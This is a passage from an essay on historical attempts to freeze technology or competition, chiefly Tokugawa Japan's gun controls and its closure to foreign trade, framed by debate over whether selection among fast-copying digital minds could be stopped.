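# Historical attempts to freeze technology or competition to protect a way of life

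## What it means to freeze a technology, and why the question is asked of digital minds

Rulers, guilds and religious communities have sometimes tried to stop a new tool, a foreign trade or a rival way of working from changing how people live. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, restricted firearms and shut out most foreigners. The Ming emperors of China forbade private trade by sea, and European craft guilds opposed machines that threatened their members' work. Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities still decide which devices their members may use. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to cite such cases because they want to know whether a society can reject a powerful technology and stick to that decision.

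A freeze is a deliberate, lasting rule against adopting a technology, or against a form of competition, made to preserve an existing order. Many technologies arrive late, or never, without any such rule. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives several examples. People had woven cloth for some five thousand years before anyone thought of the flying shuttle, which sped up the loom in 1733. In England, mechanised sawmills went unbuilt for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Neither case is a freeze, though the sawmill case comes close in effect. A pause until engineers finish their safety tests is not a freeze either, because it is only a delay. Maas similarly reserves "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely.

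It may seem odd that anyone needs a rule, when a person who dislikes a new device can leave it in the shop. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has an explanation. A market, as Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, points out, gives people a way to vote yes and no way to vote no. An opponent can decline to buy, which looks the same as indifference, and has no say over what the neighbours buy. If the neighbours' purchases will ruin his trade, declining for himself does him no good. So opponents try to move the decision out of the market. Mokyr writes a society's decision rule as a weighted mix,

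G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V,

where G_M is the market's verdict, G_D the verdict of some authorised body such as a ruler, a court or a panel of experts, and G_V the result of a vote. People fight over the weights as well as over the technology. In these terms a freeze sets α close to zero for one technology or one form of competition, and whoever then decides says no.

### Four kinds of freeze

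A ban on a tool limits who may make, own or use a particular object, as the Tokugawa shogunate's restrictions on guns did. A ban on outside contact, such as the Ming prohibition of private sea trade, closes the route by which new goods and foreign competitors arrive. A ban on rival methods within a trade restricts how producers may make a thing, as when a guild kept its weavers from using a faster loom. A community may also make rules only for its own members, as the Amish do when they decline to own cars. One government can impose several of these at once.

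Every freeze has an enforcer, such as a ruler, guild or congregation, that upholds it. Suppose that a town guild forbids a loom on which one weaver can do the work of four. A master who keeps such a loom in his attic is an inside defector, someone subject to the freeze who gains by breaking it. He gains most when every other master obeys, because their slow looms keep the price of cloth high. A weaver in the next county is an outside rival, a competitor beyond the enforcer's reach, and he breaks no rule when he undersells the town. The guild can inspect the attic and fine the master, but it can respond to the weaver in the next county only by keeping his cloth out or extending its authority.

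### How selection works

The guild in this example is trying to hold back selection, the process by which variants that copy themselves or spread faster become a larger share of a population. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The population changes as long as all three hold. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he noted that a population would evolve just as well if its members passed on their differences through culture.

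His simplest example is two strains of bacteria that start in equal numbers and grow in more broth than they can use. One strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours the first has doubled 30 times and the second 20 times, so the first outnumbers the second by about a thousand to one. (With division times a and b, the ratio grows by a factor of 2^(t(1/a − 1/b)) in time t.) Nothing has run short and no cell has attacked another. The slower strain has grown about a million-fold, but it now makes up only about a thousandth of the population.

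The surroundings can determine which variant multiplies faster. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. In the plain mixture, the original molecule and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant gains about thirty-five-fold on the original in twenty minutes. Whoever controls the mixture therefore has considerable control over which molecule wins.

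The same arithmetic applies to shops. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all the growth in American retail labour productivity during the 1990s came from new, more productive shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Almost none came from existing shops improving. The productivity gap between new branches of national chains and the single shops that went out of business played a disproportionately large part. A new branch inherits its chain's methods, while a family shop that closes may pass its methods on to nobody. A way of running a shop can therefore disappear even if the people who ran shops that way never changed their minds.

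Mokyr adds that a technology's "fitness" covers more than technical merit. Techniques compete in politics as well as in markets, and in politics, power, prejudice and persuasion help determine which ones survive. A freeze is an attempt to change what counts as fit, much as the added substance changed it in the test tube.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so someone can copy it, edit it and run it at different speeds. It might be an upload, which is a human mind transferred to a computer, or an artificial intelligence built from scratch. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason and make their own decisions. They say such minds might already exist to a very limited extent.

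Selection among digital minds could be very fast because software can be copied exactly and almost instantly, if there is hardware to run it, and the copy doesn't have to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expect that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Bostrom had earlier suggested, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If one human group doubles every 25 years and another every 50, the faster group takes five centuries to grow a thousandfold relative to the slower. For two kinds of digital mind that double every two and four days, the same shift takes forty days.

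Hardware would run out long before such growth had gone on for a year, but selection would continue, because an owner can delete an older mind and load the newest edition on the same machine. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that economic pressure could make such replacement very frequent. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they consider it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do.

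The argument does not depend on consciousness. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems in general. Users adapt systems to different purposes, which supplies variation. Developers build each system from earlier ones or imitate a competitor's, which supplies inheritance. The more useful or persuasive systems spread further. Hendrycks argues that the speed of the process depends on the number of generations, not years, and many generations of software could pass in minutes.

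Researchers disagree about how near any of this is. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning about "evolvable AI" against a critic who agreed that its uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) took up the original warning's distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. They wanted measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need controls on its copying.

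### The question, and the answers already on offer

Fast selection would be alarming if it favoured minds that people would not be glad to see flourish, and Bostrom imagined two ways this might happen. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, first the arithmetic, then the language, then the decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and intricate economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against expecting selection to lead to either outcome. He also noted that the minds people care about might die out as others take their resources, or might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks,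 like the slower bacteria in the broth.

If minds that do not value what humans value outcompete minds that do, could some power stop the competition for good, and has anyone ever managed something similar? Bostrom thinks this would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world government might qualify, and so might a superintelligent machine or a moral code whose followers enforce it on everyone else. No singleton has ever existed on Earth, so the historical evidence has to come from lesser powers that attempted smaller things.

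Two surveys of such evidence lean in opposite directions. *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, counts about forty cases in a thousand years in which a nation, culture or religious group officially banned a particular technology. Kelly finds such bans rare, hard to enforce and increasingly brief, and concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements." His evidence that they are getting shorter is a chart of each ban's length against its starting year, but he left out every ban that had not yet ended, which builds part of the trend into the chart. A ban from 1400 could last for centuries and still appear on it, whereas a ban from 1950 could appear only if it had ended within decades.

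Maas is more hopeful. His Verfassungsblog essay lists dozens of technologies that governments or firms delayed or gave up, including most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He suspects that the true number is higher, since a weapon nobody built leaves little trace in the records. But only some of his examples are freezes, because he counts projects that ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting along with those refused on principle. Both writers cite Japan's ban on guns, but Kelly says it lasted a century and Maas says 250 years.

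### Four questions for every case

Disagreements of that sort are hard to settle while each writer counts something different. Four questions make the cases easier to compare.

What did the freeze protect, and for whom? "A way of life" may belong to a whole people or to a few hundred families with a good income, and a rule often burdens people it does not protect.

A freeze's duration on paper is the time the rule stood in law or custom, while its duration in practice is the time during which it changed what most people did. Kelly concedes that it is much harder to establish whether bans work while they are in force. A law can remain in place for generations after officials have stopped applying it. Even perfect obedience doesn't show that a rule changed behavior if it forbade something hardly anyone wanted to do.

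Looking at who gained by breaking a freeze shows which insiders defected and how strongly they were tempted. The analysis should also include outside rivals, who could profit from the freeze without breaking it.

A freeze can end because its enforcer repeals the rule or loses the power to uphold it, or because the rule lapses once the forbidden thing is obsolete. Some freezes have not ended, and for those it is useful to know what it takes to maintain them.

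The official motive for a freeze often differs from the real one, so claims about what it protected need particular care. According to Mokyr, most historical resistance to new techniques came from people who stood to lose income. Owners of old machines seldom fought, since they could take the loss and buy new ones. Craftsmen fought because they could not sell a skill that had taken decades to learn and buy another. An institution's motives can also change. Many guilds began by organising training and mutual insurance, and turned against new techniques only later.

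Suspicion can go too far, however. Maas observes that when a state gives up a weapon out of moral scruple or fear of the risks, later readers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. The preamble to an edict is good evidence of what the rulers who issued it wanted people to believe. To work out their own aims, it helps to look at whom they exempted, which offences they punished most harshly, and who was better off ten years later.

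## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Kelly and Maas give very different lengths for Japan's ban on guns. The ban is hard to date partly because no shogun ever issued a general one. The Tokugawa government licensed guns, counted them and supervised the smiths who made them, and after 1638 its warriors fought no serious war for more than two centuries. Whether this amounts to a freeze depends on whether one means owning guns, making them, improving them or using them in combat.

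### The spread of the matchlock

The traditional account begins in 1543, when a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. The traders carried matchlocks, muskets that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of land and transport (MLIT), the island's lord immediately bought two and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them. The chronicle behind this story was written sixty-three years later and glorifies the lord's family. Conlan (2003), reviewing a book about the island, points out that other firearms had reached Japan earlier. In 1466 an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, startled bystanders in Kyoto by setting one off.

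Lords at first used the new guns largely as presents for one another. Murase's (村瀬) *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student thesis on the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, a village near Lake Biwa, quotes a letter from about 1553–55 that was sent with a gift of a Kunitomo gun. In 1550 a courtier in Kyoto recorded in his diary that a gunshot had killed a single soldier, presumably because such deaths were still unusual. Five years later the Takeda family sent 300 guns to one castle. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga had 1,000 or 3,000 guns, depending on the version, and popular histories credit him with inventing volley fire there. Conlan notes that historians have become sceptical of the accounts of that battle.

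Guns were clearly important in Japanese warfare by the 1590s. Gunners made up about 30 per cent of the army that invaded Korea in 1592. The Date family of northern Japan fielded 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers that year. In the campaign of 1600, which brought the Tokugawa to power, it fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of just under 2,700.

### Perrin's argument

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, published *Giving Up the Gun* in 1979. As a young soldier in the Korean War, he had learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the same Chinese frontier centuries before him. This did not fit his picture of samurai with two swords, and he wanted to know what had happened to the guns.

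*A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a historian's review of Perrin's book, summarises his argument. Perrin held that by the late sixteenth century the Japanese probably had more and better guns than any European nation, and used them more skilfully. Beginning in 1603, they gave them up mainly because the samurai objected, not because they had failed to master the technology. A warrior spent years learning the sword, the spear and the bow, yet a peasant with a matchlock and a little training could kill him. The rulers therefore made gun-making a government monopoly and allowed only a tiny output, and the use of guns dwindled until it ceased. Kirkus Reviews, in its own 1979 summary of the book, put the turning point after 1637 and called the episode history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock.

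In his afterword, Perrin disputed the belief that people will inevitably use any technology they have invented, so that once someone learns to alter DNA, nobody will ever stop altering it. He thought the example of Japan was enough to refute this belief, because the country had become expert with guns, given them up, and continued to live well. He offered the example as encouragement to people trying to control nuclear weapons. He also concluded that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life." Watt enjoyed the book but doubted that events in a feudal society, closed to outsiders, during a long peace proved much about technology in general.

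The story that Japan gave up the gun still spread widely. An MIT OpenCourseWare course sheet (2003) includes a question about what conditions made it possible for Japan to do so. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the story through the arms-control literature, including a 2012 chapter that ranks Japan's gun-control programme as the most successful. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, accepted the same history but drew the opposite lesson, that giving up the gun had required an isolated island and a dictatorship.

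Historians working in Japanese archives had meanwhile rejected the central claim. Enomoto's article brings together their findings, which date mostly from the 1980s onwards and had been read by few writers in English. She also notes that David Howell, who writes in English, had reached a similar conclusion. Guns were common in Tokugawa villages, and Howell argues that this was because villagers regarded them as farm tools for most of the period.

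### Who owned guns

The counts that Enomoto gives come mainly from the historians Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei.

| Place and year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, 1634 | 1,630 | Major parts of the domain only |
| Kumamoto domain, 1641 | 2,173 | Major parts of the domain only |
| Matsumoto domain, 1687 | More than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
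| Shiiba mountain villages, 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages, 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu domain, 1863 | 158 | Under a rule of 1633, the lord had to keep 80 for the shogunate |

Shiiba had almost one gun for every two households in 1745, and about a third more guns ninety years later. Such figures cannot be scaled up to the whole country, because mountain villages had more boar and deer to shoot than villages on the plains. One estimate, based on the size of the samurai population, puts the number of guns in circulation during the period at 150,000 to 200,000. But in Matsumoto, villagers owned five guns for every one held by a warrior. If other domains were at all similar, the true total was much higher.

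A breakdown of what appears to be the same Matsumoto survey lists 439 guns for frightening animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. The domain let villagers keep these guns, about half the total, and confiscated the other 500.

The aftermath of the period's one great rising suggests that the shogunate did not want to disarm the peasantry, since it could hardly have had a better reason or opportunity to do so. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 villagers, many of them practised shots because they hunted, rebelled against their lords at Shimabara and Amakusa in western Japan. The government needed an army of about 120,000, with cannon, to defeat them. It killed most of the rebels and their families, some 37,000 people by the usual estimate. The lord responsible for Amakusa then confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from those who were left. The shogunate dismissed him for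 failing to prevent the rising, and in 1639 his successor gave the weapons back.

### The sword hunt and the licensing of guns

Accounts of Japanese disarmament usually start half a century earlier, with Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified the country. The first article of his Sword Hunting Ordinance of 1588 ordered villagers to surrender their swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons. The second article mentioned only swords and short swords, and the collectors seem to have followed the second. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and apparently no guns. A list from 1590 includes 26 guns among some 3,100 items.

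On Enomoto's reading of the Japanese research, Hideyoshi mainly wanted to make rank visible by having warriors, but not villagers, wear two swords in public. Other orders from his government let villagers keep guns for shooting animals, and in three areas near his castle he banned firing guns but not owning them. Lords applied the ordinance much as they liked. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto required ordinary villagers to carry short swords and fined those who went out without them.

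The Tokugawa shogunate cared more about what people did with weapons. In 1610 it threatened to wipe out any village whose inhabitants used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. Licensing came later and began in the Kantō, the region around the shogun's capital at Edo (now Tokyo), where officials feared that masterless samurai would arm themselves and turn to banditry. A 1657 order limited guns there to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops. In 1661 the shogunate told lords and magistrates in the region to issue licences to hunters and confiscate any other guns they found. It repeated the instruction in 1675, which suggests that some had ignored it.

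Tsunayoshi, the fifth shogun, extended these controls to the rest of the country. He wanted less everyday violence, and his "laws of compassion" also protected dogs and other animals. From 1685 nobody could use a gun without the local lord's permission. In 1687 the shogunate appointed a commissioner of firearms to find unregistered guns in the Kantō.

A hunter under this system owned his gun, maintained it himself and fired live rounds. A farmer could get a licence for a "scare gun", which in principle belonged to the lord. He borrowed it for a season or a year, carried a wooden tag showing he was entitled to it, and was supposed to load it with powder but no ball. Licences for self-defence were rare.

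The domain kept the gun register, but the village did most of the work of managing the guns. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year, but the other villagers thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted more. Elsewhere villagers sealed a gun that nobody was using, and they had to tell the domain before repairing or replacing one. The village also paid for repairs. In 1729 Sanbagawa, a village in the hills north-west of Edo, spent more than 11 ryō (gold coins) on repairing 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels.

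Some villagers broke these rules by pawning their guns. Others bought or made unregistered "hidden guns" because legal replacements were slow to arrive and boar ate the crops in the meantime. An owner of a hidden gun was an inside defector, but usually a modest one, because he gained a better harvest and his neighbours, who might have reported him, lost nothing.

Fujiki and Takei infer from the conduct of both sides that lords and villagers were also restrained by a tacit agreement not to shoot each other. Villagers who marched to demand lower taxes often brought guns and fired them as signals to other marchers. Lords seldom fired on a crowd. By the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade them to do so unless the protesters had used guns too, but Enomoto thinks fear of punishment was only part of the reason. A lord who shot his own villagers risked losing their acceptance of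 his right to rule. The Shimabara rising was exceptional partly because the rebels and the army did shoot at each other.

### What the gunsmiths made

Perrin's argument relied heavily on a collapse in gun-making. The records support him more on this point, but several of the figures cited cannot be right as stated.

Most guns came from Kunitomo, in what is now the city of Nagahama, and the port of Sakai, near Osaka. Kunitomo had no monopoly in practice, since Sakai went on taking large orders, although Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, is usually said to have given Kunitomo one in 1607 and forbidden its smiths to work elsewhere. One document that seems to support this account is a letter of 1608 recalling the smiths to their village and promising them stipends. It survives only in a version that one faction of the smiths produced in 1812 during a dispute, saying it had lost the original.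 Murase suspects that the letter was meant to justify the faction's power over the other smiths. The shogunate did have power over Kunitomo as its dominant customer, and the smiths there offered to give up their stipends if it would order more guns.

The authorities in Sakai relied on reports from the gun trade. Under a 1696 agreement, a smith who received an order for a gun firing balls of about 38 grams or more had to tell the town magistrate immediately, while orders for smaller guns had to be reported monthly. At the end of each year, the heads of the trade gave the magistrate in Osaka a ledger of orders, shop sales and repairs.

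The production figures most often quoted for Kunitomo, 387 guns for 1625–73 and 284 for 1706–14, are probably yearly orders rather than totals for each period. Writers cite them as proof of decline, but as totals they would show a rise, from about eight guns a year to more than thirty. Murase reports that the shogunate ordered 100 guns from Kunitomo in 1633 alone, and that its order for 1672 came to 501 ryō. If the smiths were making eight guns a year, each one cost more than 60 ryō, at a time when a gun was a fairly ordinary piece of ironwork. If 387 was the size of a single year's order, the price was about 1.3 ryō, which is much easier to believe, since smiths at Sakai charged about 0.7 ryō a gun just for repairs in 1751. The small order of 1633 shows that the number varied from year to year. If the figures are yearly orders, they show a decline of about a quarter. The shogunate's spending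 also fell, first to 300 ryō a year and later to 200.

One published figure for Sakai around 1700 is about 500 guns a year, and another is fewer than 50. The larger one is right. *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 藪田, 2023), a study of the town's blade-makers and gunsmiths, uses an official handbook that records orders from 1652 to 1694. Orders fell steadily over that period to just under 500 a year, shared among 70 to 100 smiths, or about six guns each. After describing the trade's misery, Yabuta remarks that these numbers justify the title of Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*.

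Gun production began to fall later than Perrin's account implies, however. Sakai, in ruins after the siege of Osaka in 1615, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s. In 1653 it made 3,883, fifty years after the Tokugawa took power and fifteen years after the last battle at Shimabara.

After the slump, gunsmiths worked mainly on repairs. Records of large jobs at Sakai cover sixteen years between 1708 and 1742, and new guns appear in only four of them, forty or fifty at a time. Lords instead paid to have old guns overhauled, commonly between 50 and 100 in one order, which suggests that they had not given up firearms. The lord of Takatori sent 349 in four separate years. Yabuta points out that guns from the castle armouries were by then about a century old and must have been in poor condition.

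The shogunate watched even this trade closely. In 1743 its chief officer at Osaka castle heard that two smiths had accepted an order for 800 new guns from a single lord. Officials summoned and questioned both men. The order turned out to be to repair 250 old guns, but from then on smiths had to submit a written statement for any job of 50 guns or more.

### How control loosened

The government began to relax its rules on villagers' guns within a few years of Tsunayoshi's death in 1709. Yoshimune, shogun from 1716, encouraged farmers to shoot animals with live ammunition instead of just scaring them. In 1722 his government told its officials to treat the scare gun as an obsolete category, since a scare gun loaded with a ball was a hunting gun. As farmers cleared new land and met more boar and deer, officials invited villages to apply for as many guns as they needed to protect their crops.

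The gunsmiths benefited too. Kunitomo won permission to take private orders in 1731, and in 1746 the authorities let Sakai make guns for farmers and hunters. According to the account books of one Sakai house, the Inoue, it had orders for 29 new guns in 1752 and repaired 153 old ones. By the early 1840s it was taking orders for more than 200 new guns a year from warriors, farmers and hunters. Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, describes the old families that had led the trade since the civil wars as declining steadily while the Inoue expanded.

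Sakai's gun trade as a whole recovered. In 1842 the town's nineteen gunsmith houses had 239 lords and other great warriors as regular customers, and in the early 1860s its orders came to more than 1,500. Yabuta attributes the revival partly to the shogunate's late-eighteenth-century and later campaign to get warriors to practise their skills, and partly to fear of Russian ships in the north. Customers also began to ask for heavier guns. The smiths were still making matchlocks, and their trade collapsed after 1865, when Western rifles replaced those guns.

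Control failed differently in the countryside, where more people lost their land in the nineteenth century, some of them joined gangs, and the gangs acquired guns. In a series of orders between 1805 and 1839, the shogunate told peasants not to study martial arts, including shooting, and tried to bring hidden guns into the open. Inspectors found hidden guns in 498 Kantō villages in the late 1830s. They usually registered useful guns, took unnecessary ones out of service and promised not to punish the owners. Before the inspectors reached Sanbagawa in 1839, the village counted 94 guns. A recount a few days later found six more.

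Howell dates the real change to the 1840s, when people in the villages around Edo began to think of guns as weapons. Villagers gathered their guns to drive off gangs, and the authorities, which had tried for generations to prevent this, rewarded them and urged them to form patrols. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised the government two hunters and twelve other men with guns.

The licensing system lasted only a few years after the shogunate fell. In 1872 the new Meiji government issued its own regulations, which required a licence for military guns and left hunting guns unregulated. Enomoto traces Japan's present strict law to the Allied occupation, which in 1945 ordered a reluctant Japanese government to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946 officials had collected almost 396,000 rifles and more than 384,000 hunting guns.

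### What was frozen, and why

For about two centuries under the Tokugawa, Japan stopped using guns in war and largely stopped improving them, though the regime did not freeze gun ownership. Flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a matchlock's burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. But they remained diplomatic gifts and curiosities, while smiths kept making matchlocks that a soldier of 1600 would have known how to use.

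The air gun is a clearer example of a ban than the flintlock, which came much earlier and which nobody had to forbid. In 1818 Kunitomo Ikkansai, a smith visiting Edo, repaired a Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had failed to fix, and the next year he built a better one. The lord who had commissioned it advised him to keep it quiet, because the shogunate might prohibit such a weapon if word spread. The shogunate banned air guns in 1820. Ikkansai made fourteen of them before he went home.

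Peace accounts for much of the stagnation. A lord with no enemy had little reason to replace a working matchlock, and the repair orders show that lords wanted to keep their guns but saw no need for better ones. When they began to worry about foreign ships, they bought more. Peace explains the timing less well, because Sakai's gunmakers were not at their busiest until years after the fighting had ended.

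Regulation fits the timing better. Production fell most steeply in the years after the orders of 1657 and 1661, and again around 1690–1700, after Tsunayoshi had made the controls national. It recovered once smiths could sell to farmers. The rules also helped to keep the peace on which they depended. Smiths had to report large orders, and guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns bound for Edo, so a lord would have found it difficult to rearm in secret. His neighbours could therefore keep their old guns without much risk. If one lord had equipped his men with better weapons, the others would have been under pressure to follow, as they had been when the matchlock spread so quickly before 1600.

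The third explanation, that warriors despised the gun, is what made Perrin's book so appealing, but it has the least evidence. In *Displaying Authority*, a thesis on Tokugawa ceremony, Lauro (2012) traces the saying that guns were "for cowards alone" to a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1570, and who also reported that the Japanese had no guns when their lords were buying them by the hundred. Tokugawa warriors trained with guns and paraded them, rather than leaving them to the peasants as they would have done if they had found them shameful. Marksmanship became a recognised martial art, with its own schools and secret scrolls. The shogun Hidetada introduced a ceremonial salvo at New Year in 1620, and when a later shogun's young heir visited a shrine in 1642, his procession included ten matchlocks in scarlet covers. In the 1820s, a Dutch resident watched the governor of Nagasaki go hunting with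 so many guns that he took it for a military inspection.

Warriors' attitudes may still have mattered in a less dramatic way, by helping to keep the matchlock's design unchanged because they had come to respect it. People are unlikely to redesign a gun that their family decorates, carries in funeral processions and hands down as an heirloom.

The duration that Kelly and Maas disagree about therefore depends on which restraint is measured. National licensing was formally in force from the 1680s to the 1870s, a little under two centuries. The restraint on shooting people was older and mostly unwritten, and it held from the end of the Shimabara rising until villagers and gangs began to fight each other with guns in the 1840s. The slump in gun-making lasted about a century, from the 1660s to the middle of the eighteenth century. The villagers of Shiiba had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836, so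 in practice there was no freeze on guns there.

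## Japan's closure to the outside world and its ban on new goods

A lord in Tokugawa Japan could safely keep his old matchlocks only as long as no other lord could buy better guns abroad. From the 1630s the shogunate made such purchases very difficult by banning its subjects from travelling overseas and taking control of most foreign trade. In 1721 it also banned craftsmen and merchants from introducing new kinds of goods. The closure lasted more than two hundred years, but the ban on new goods seems to have had much less effect.

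### The edicts of the 1630s

Some Europeans had left before the closure began. The English shut their trading post in 1623 because it was unprofitable, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish the next year. Between 1633 and 1639 the third Tokugawa shogun, Iemitsu, issued a series of increasingly strict orders, most of them addressed to the two magistrates of Nagasaki, a port in the south-west. The order of 1633 still allowed people to sail if they had a licence (summarised in an EBSCO reference article). *Voices of Early Modern Japan* (Vaporis, 2012) translates the order of 1635, which forbade Japanese ships and Japanese people to go abroad. Anyone who tried to leave secretly, or who came home after living overseas, faced execution. Thousands of Japanese in the trading towns of Southeast Asia therefore became permanent exiles.

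Other articles of the edict dealt with Christianity. The University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*, a translation of a version dated 1636, includes a reward of 200 or 300 pieces of silver for anyone who revealed where a missionary was hiding. In 1639 the shogunate expelled the Portuguese, whose ships had brought most of the missionaries. The next year Macao, the Portuguese base on the Chinese coast, sent envoys to ask for trade to resume. The shogunate executed 61 members of the party and sent the other 13 home with news of the executions.

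The Dutch and the Chinese could stay, but only at Nagasaki. In 1641 the Dutch had to move to Dejima, a tiny artificial island in the harbour. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) describes how merchants acting for the shogun's treasury bought the cargo there, and the shogun then sold it to Japanese wholesalers. Nobody else in Japan could trade with the Dutch, and the Dutch could not travel around the country on business.

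Iemitsu also banned building ships that could carry more than 500 koku of rice, or about 90,000 litres. *A History of the Japanese People*, an old general history, says he did this to prevent ventures overseas. But the shogunate soon exempted merchant ships, which suggests that it was also worried about lords with fleets.

### Why the shogunate did it

Much of the text of the edicts concerns Christianity. The shogunate feared that converts might obey a priest before their lord, and the priests came from countries with colonies in Asia. Many of the villagers who rebelled at Shimabara in 1637 were Christians, and the shogunate expelled the Portuguese the year after it defeated the rebels. But the rebellion does not explain the ban on travel, which began two years earlier. The shogunate was also not hostile to every Christian country. The Dutch were Protestants who sent no missionaries, and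 they had lent a ship to bombard the rebels.

The shogunate's treatment of the Dutch suggests that it also wanted to stop lords from growing rich on foreign trade. Until 1641 the Dutch traded at Hirado, a port that belonged to a local lord. The shogunate then moved them to Nagasaki, which it governed directly, and so took the lord's income from the trade for itself. Fear of missionaries alone would not have required the move. The western lords, some of whom had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600, had the best harbours for trade with the continent and therefore lost the most from the closure.

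Worries about losing metal explain the later tightening of trade better than the original closure. Japan mined a great deal of silver and used it to pay for Chinese silk, and writers often list keeping silver in the country among the shogunate's reasons for the closure. But silver went on leaving through Nagasaki for decades after the edicts, and the shogunate did not forbid the Dutch to export it until 1668. Yao (八百, 1996), in *近世オランダ貿易の成立と展開*, a thesis on the Dutch trade, describes how trade expanded from 1695, when merchants began to exchange extra cargoes for copper. Japan's mines were producing less copper while demand for it rose, and in 1715 the shogunate cut the trade to match the copper it could export. Historians working from Japanese sources have treated the 1715 rules as a turning point, but the Dutch recorded more concern about changes to Japan's gold coins.

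### Closed or managed?

The Japanese word for the closed country, *sakoku*, dates only from 1801, when an interpreter at Nagasaki translated an essay by a German physician who had lived on Dejima. In *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984), the historian Ronald Toby disputed the idea that Japan was closed and argued that the shogunate had an active foreign policy in Asia. It received embassies from Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom and used them to show its own lords that foreign rulers recognised its authority. On this view, the edicts let the shogunate decide who dealt with foreigners, and it did not want to end all such dealings.

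The cloth trade in Kyoto fits Toby's account. *室町巻物問屋文書目録・解題* (1997), a catalogue of the papers of the city's dealers in imported cloth, describes the official routes. Licensed merchants bid at Nagasaki for Chinese and Dutch cloth and sent it to wholesalers in Kyoto, who auctioned it to the dealers. Korean goods came through the Kyoto mansion of the lord of Tsushima, an island domain between Japan and Korea, and Ryukyuan goods came through that of the lord of Satsuma, in the far south-west. Only these dealers could bid for the Korean and Ryukyuan goods.

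Goods left Japan by the same routes. According to SamuraiWiki, copper went through Tsushima to Korea, where the court needed it for coins, and through Satsuma to Ryukyu, which could send it on to China as tribute. The shogunate had therefore left the lords of Tsushima and Satsuma with their own foreign trade, and Satsuma later helped overthrow the shogunate.

There was also illegal trade. Documents that Yamaguchi University published from the archive of the lords of Hagi, on the western coast, record orders between 1717 and 1723 to drive away Chinese ships, which had begun to appear there often. Some had probably come to smuggle, since the rules of 1715 had reduced the number allowed to trade at Nagasaki.

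By the nineteenth century, though, "closed" was a fair description of the economy. Bernhofen and Brown report that 10 to 15 Chinese junks a year came to Nagasaki at the trade's peak in the eighteenth century, but only three or four a year came in the 1820s. By the mid-1840s, Japan's annual trade through Nagasaki amounted to 1.2 cents of exports per person, in Mexican silver dollars, and about 0.4 cents of imports. In 1860, the first full year of open trade, exports reached 17 cents per person and imports 7.2. Toby's correction applies best to the seventeenth century and to relations between governments. Ordinary Japanese people could not legally travel abroad at any time between 1635 and 1866.

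### The order of 1721

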